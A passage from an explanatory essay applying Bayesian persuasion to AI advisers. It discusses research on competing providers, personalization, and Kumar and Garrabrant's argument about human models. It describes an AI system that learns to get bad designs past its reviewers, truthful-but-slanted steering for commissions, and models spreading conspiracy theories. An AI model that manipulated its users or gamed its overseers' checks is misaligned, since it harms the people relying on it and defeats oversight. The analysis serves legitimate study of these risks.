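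The argument weakens if some patients need no drug. Both companies would rather sell something than nothing, and the average now includes the 0.1 only when the doctor prescribes. The closest fit has an ε of 0.05, so she could lose up to 0.1, half the bonus, under the guarantee. Adding a third provider that earned 0.2 whenever she prescribed nothing would make the condition hold exactly again. Shoppers have the same problem when every assistant earns money from a sale and none from telling them not to buy.

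The prosecutor and defense attorney don't meet the condition, because no weighted average of their payoffs depends on whether the defendant is guilty. The judge still learns everything, so the condition, though enough to protect a receiver, isn't always necessary.

Collina and colleagues also consider developers who all try to match the user's goals but miss at random. The errors tend to cancel in the average, but for two actions and two states, the paper's formula requires 254 independent models to be 95 percent sure that the average is within 0.1 of the user's payoff. Real developers use similar data and methods, so their errors probably cancel less well.

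In a test of the condition, GPT-4.1-mini judged 1,000 ethical scenarios using 100 variations of one prompt. The target was the same model's answers to the original prompt. The best weighted combination of the variations had about half the squared error of the best single variation. When the target was real people's movie ratings, the best combination cut the error by more than 70 percent. The simple average did poorly, and for movies it was worse than the best single variation.

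These results show that a suitable combination can exist among models with different errors. They are weaker evidence about companies with commercial interests, because the variations all came from one model and involved no such interests. In separate simulations of the competition, with up to six providers, the user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees. Adding a second provider usually helped her considerably.

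Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their model is highly stylized. It assumes that the providers reach an equilibrium of a very complex game and that the user draws correct conclusions from what she hears. They add that assuming commitment will become less realistic as AI systems keep more memory and change over time.

### When rivals can personalize

Learning about each receiver gives a lone sender more power, but it may weaken senders who compete. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users with different goals. It compares providers that can offer each user a separate policy with providers that must offer everyone the same one.

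In a version of their example, two users can each guess a number from 1 to 10 or decline to guess. A user gets 1 for a correct guess, 0 for a wrong one, and 0.2 for declining. Two companies know the number. Company A gets 0.25 if the first user guesses correctly and 0.75 if the second declines. Company B's payoffs are the same with the users swapped.

Without help, a guess is worth only 0.1 on average, so both users decline and each company earns 0.75. If company A had to tell both users or neither, telling them would cut its earnings to 0.25, so it would tell neither. Company B would do the same, and the users would learn nothing.

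With separate policies, company A can tell only the first user and earn an extra 0.25, and company B can do the same with the second user. Both users then guess correctly and score 1, but each company ends up with 0.25. Collina and colleagues compare this to a classic result about prices. When competing firms can set a different price for each customer, each firm has a reason to undercut the other for every customer, and customers benefit.

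Under a version of the averaging condition, every user provably does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned provider. But that provider knows only what every relevant company knows, so if only one company knows about its drug's side effect, competition may not reveal it.

Users must also be able to tell which policy serves them best. A reviewer can help by testing a model and publishing the results, but those results apply to other users only if the model treats everyone alike.

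### Keeping the sender ignorant

A different approach is to build AI systems that know little about people. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) recommends more research on systems that work without models of human preferences, judgment or behavior. One reason it gives is that a system with an accurate model of people is close in design to one that uses the model to manipulate them, so a small error in building the first could produce the second.

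They also argue that such systems are harder to check. In their example, an AI system designs a mass transit network for a city, and people review the design before anyone builds it. If the system knows about transport but not about the reviewers, a design that looks good to them is probably good. If it also knows what reviewers look for, it may have learned to satisfy them instead of designing a good network.

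Suppose 20 of every 100 designs are good, and reviewers approve all the good ones and a tenth of the bad ones. They approve 28 designs, of which 71 percent are good. If the system can adjust every bad design to get it past the reviewers, they approve all 100, and only 20 percent are good. The reviewers are as careful as before, but their approval no longer helps distinguish good designs from bad ones.

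A sender's ignorance of the receiver's threshold can also hurt the receiver. If the prosecutor thinks the judge's threshold is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, he has no reason to slant the evidence, but he also has no reason to provide any. If tests cost him even a little, he orders none, and the judge loses evidence she could have used.

Kumar and Garrabrant give several reasons why systems without human models are hard to build and use. People want AI to do things that depend on human preferences, which are hard to state fully in advance. Even an abstract puzzle reveals something about the people who wrote it. Supervising a system also teaches it about its supervisors. Language models learn from so much human writing that nobody can keep them ignorant of people in general.

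Limiting what a system knows about a particular person is more practical. A company could keep a shopping assistant from seeing a customer's past purchases, her budget or how sure she needs to be before she buys. Such limits matter most when she depends on a single assistant, but when several providers compete for her, they may stop one of the providers from offering her something better.

The receiver can also choose which facts to hide. A judge who fixes a strict standard should publish it, because it works only if the prosecutor responds to it. She should keep the results of her private test secret, because the prosecutor would use them to win more convictions.

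### Choosing the sender's goal

One objection to applying this theory to AI is that developers choose what they train a system to do, whereas nobody chose what the prosecutor wants. Developers could therefore penalize a system heavily for refusing to reveal what it knows. On this view, the harder problem is getting the system to tell the truth, which Bayesian persuasion assumes the sender does.

Giving the prosecutor a different goal would solve the judge's problem. Suppose he still earns 1 for each conviction but loses 2 whenever the convicted person is innocent. He now loses 1 overall for each innocent person his test matches, so he orders the DNA test instead. The judge then gets every verdict right without binding herself or finding him an opponent.

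Untruthfulness is also a pressing problem in current AI systems, and the models that promoted conspiracy theories succeeded largely through false claims. But a truthful sender can still steer a receiver. The prosecutor never lies, and he wins 60 convictions because the judge can rely on his reports. If developers made an AI system perfectly truthful but let it keep earning a commission on every sale, they would give it the credibility that the prosecutor's method requires.

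The person who chooses a model's goal is usually not the person who receives its advice. A drug company that sponsors a diagnostic model can give it exactly the goal the company wants, and better training methods would only make the model pursue that goal more reliably. A doctor who receives the model's advice can't change its goal, but she can use a competitor's model or demand stronger evidence.

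Even a developer who wants to serve the user has to check the results. To fine the prosecutor for convicting innocent people, someone must find out later who was innocent. To penalize an AI system for withholding information, someone must know what it could have said. A penalty for refusing to answer is easier to enforce, but it wouldn't help the judge, whose problem is that the prosecutor didn't order the DNA test. The prosecutor already reports everything the blood-group test shows.
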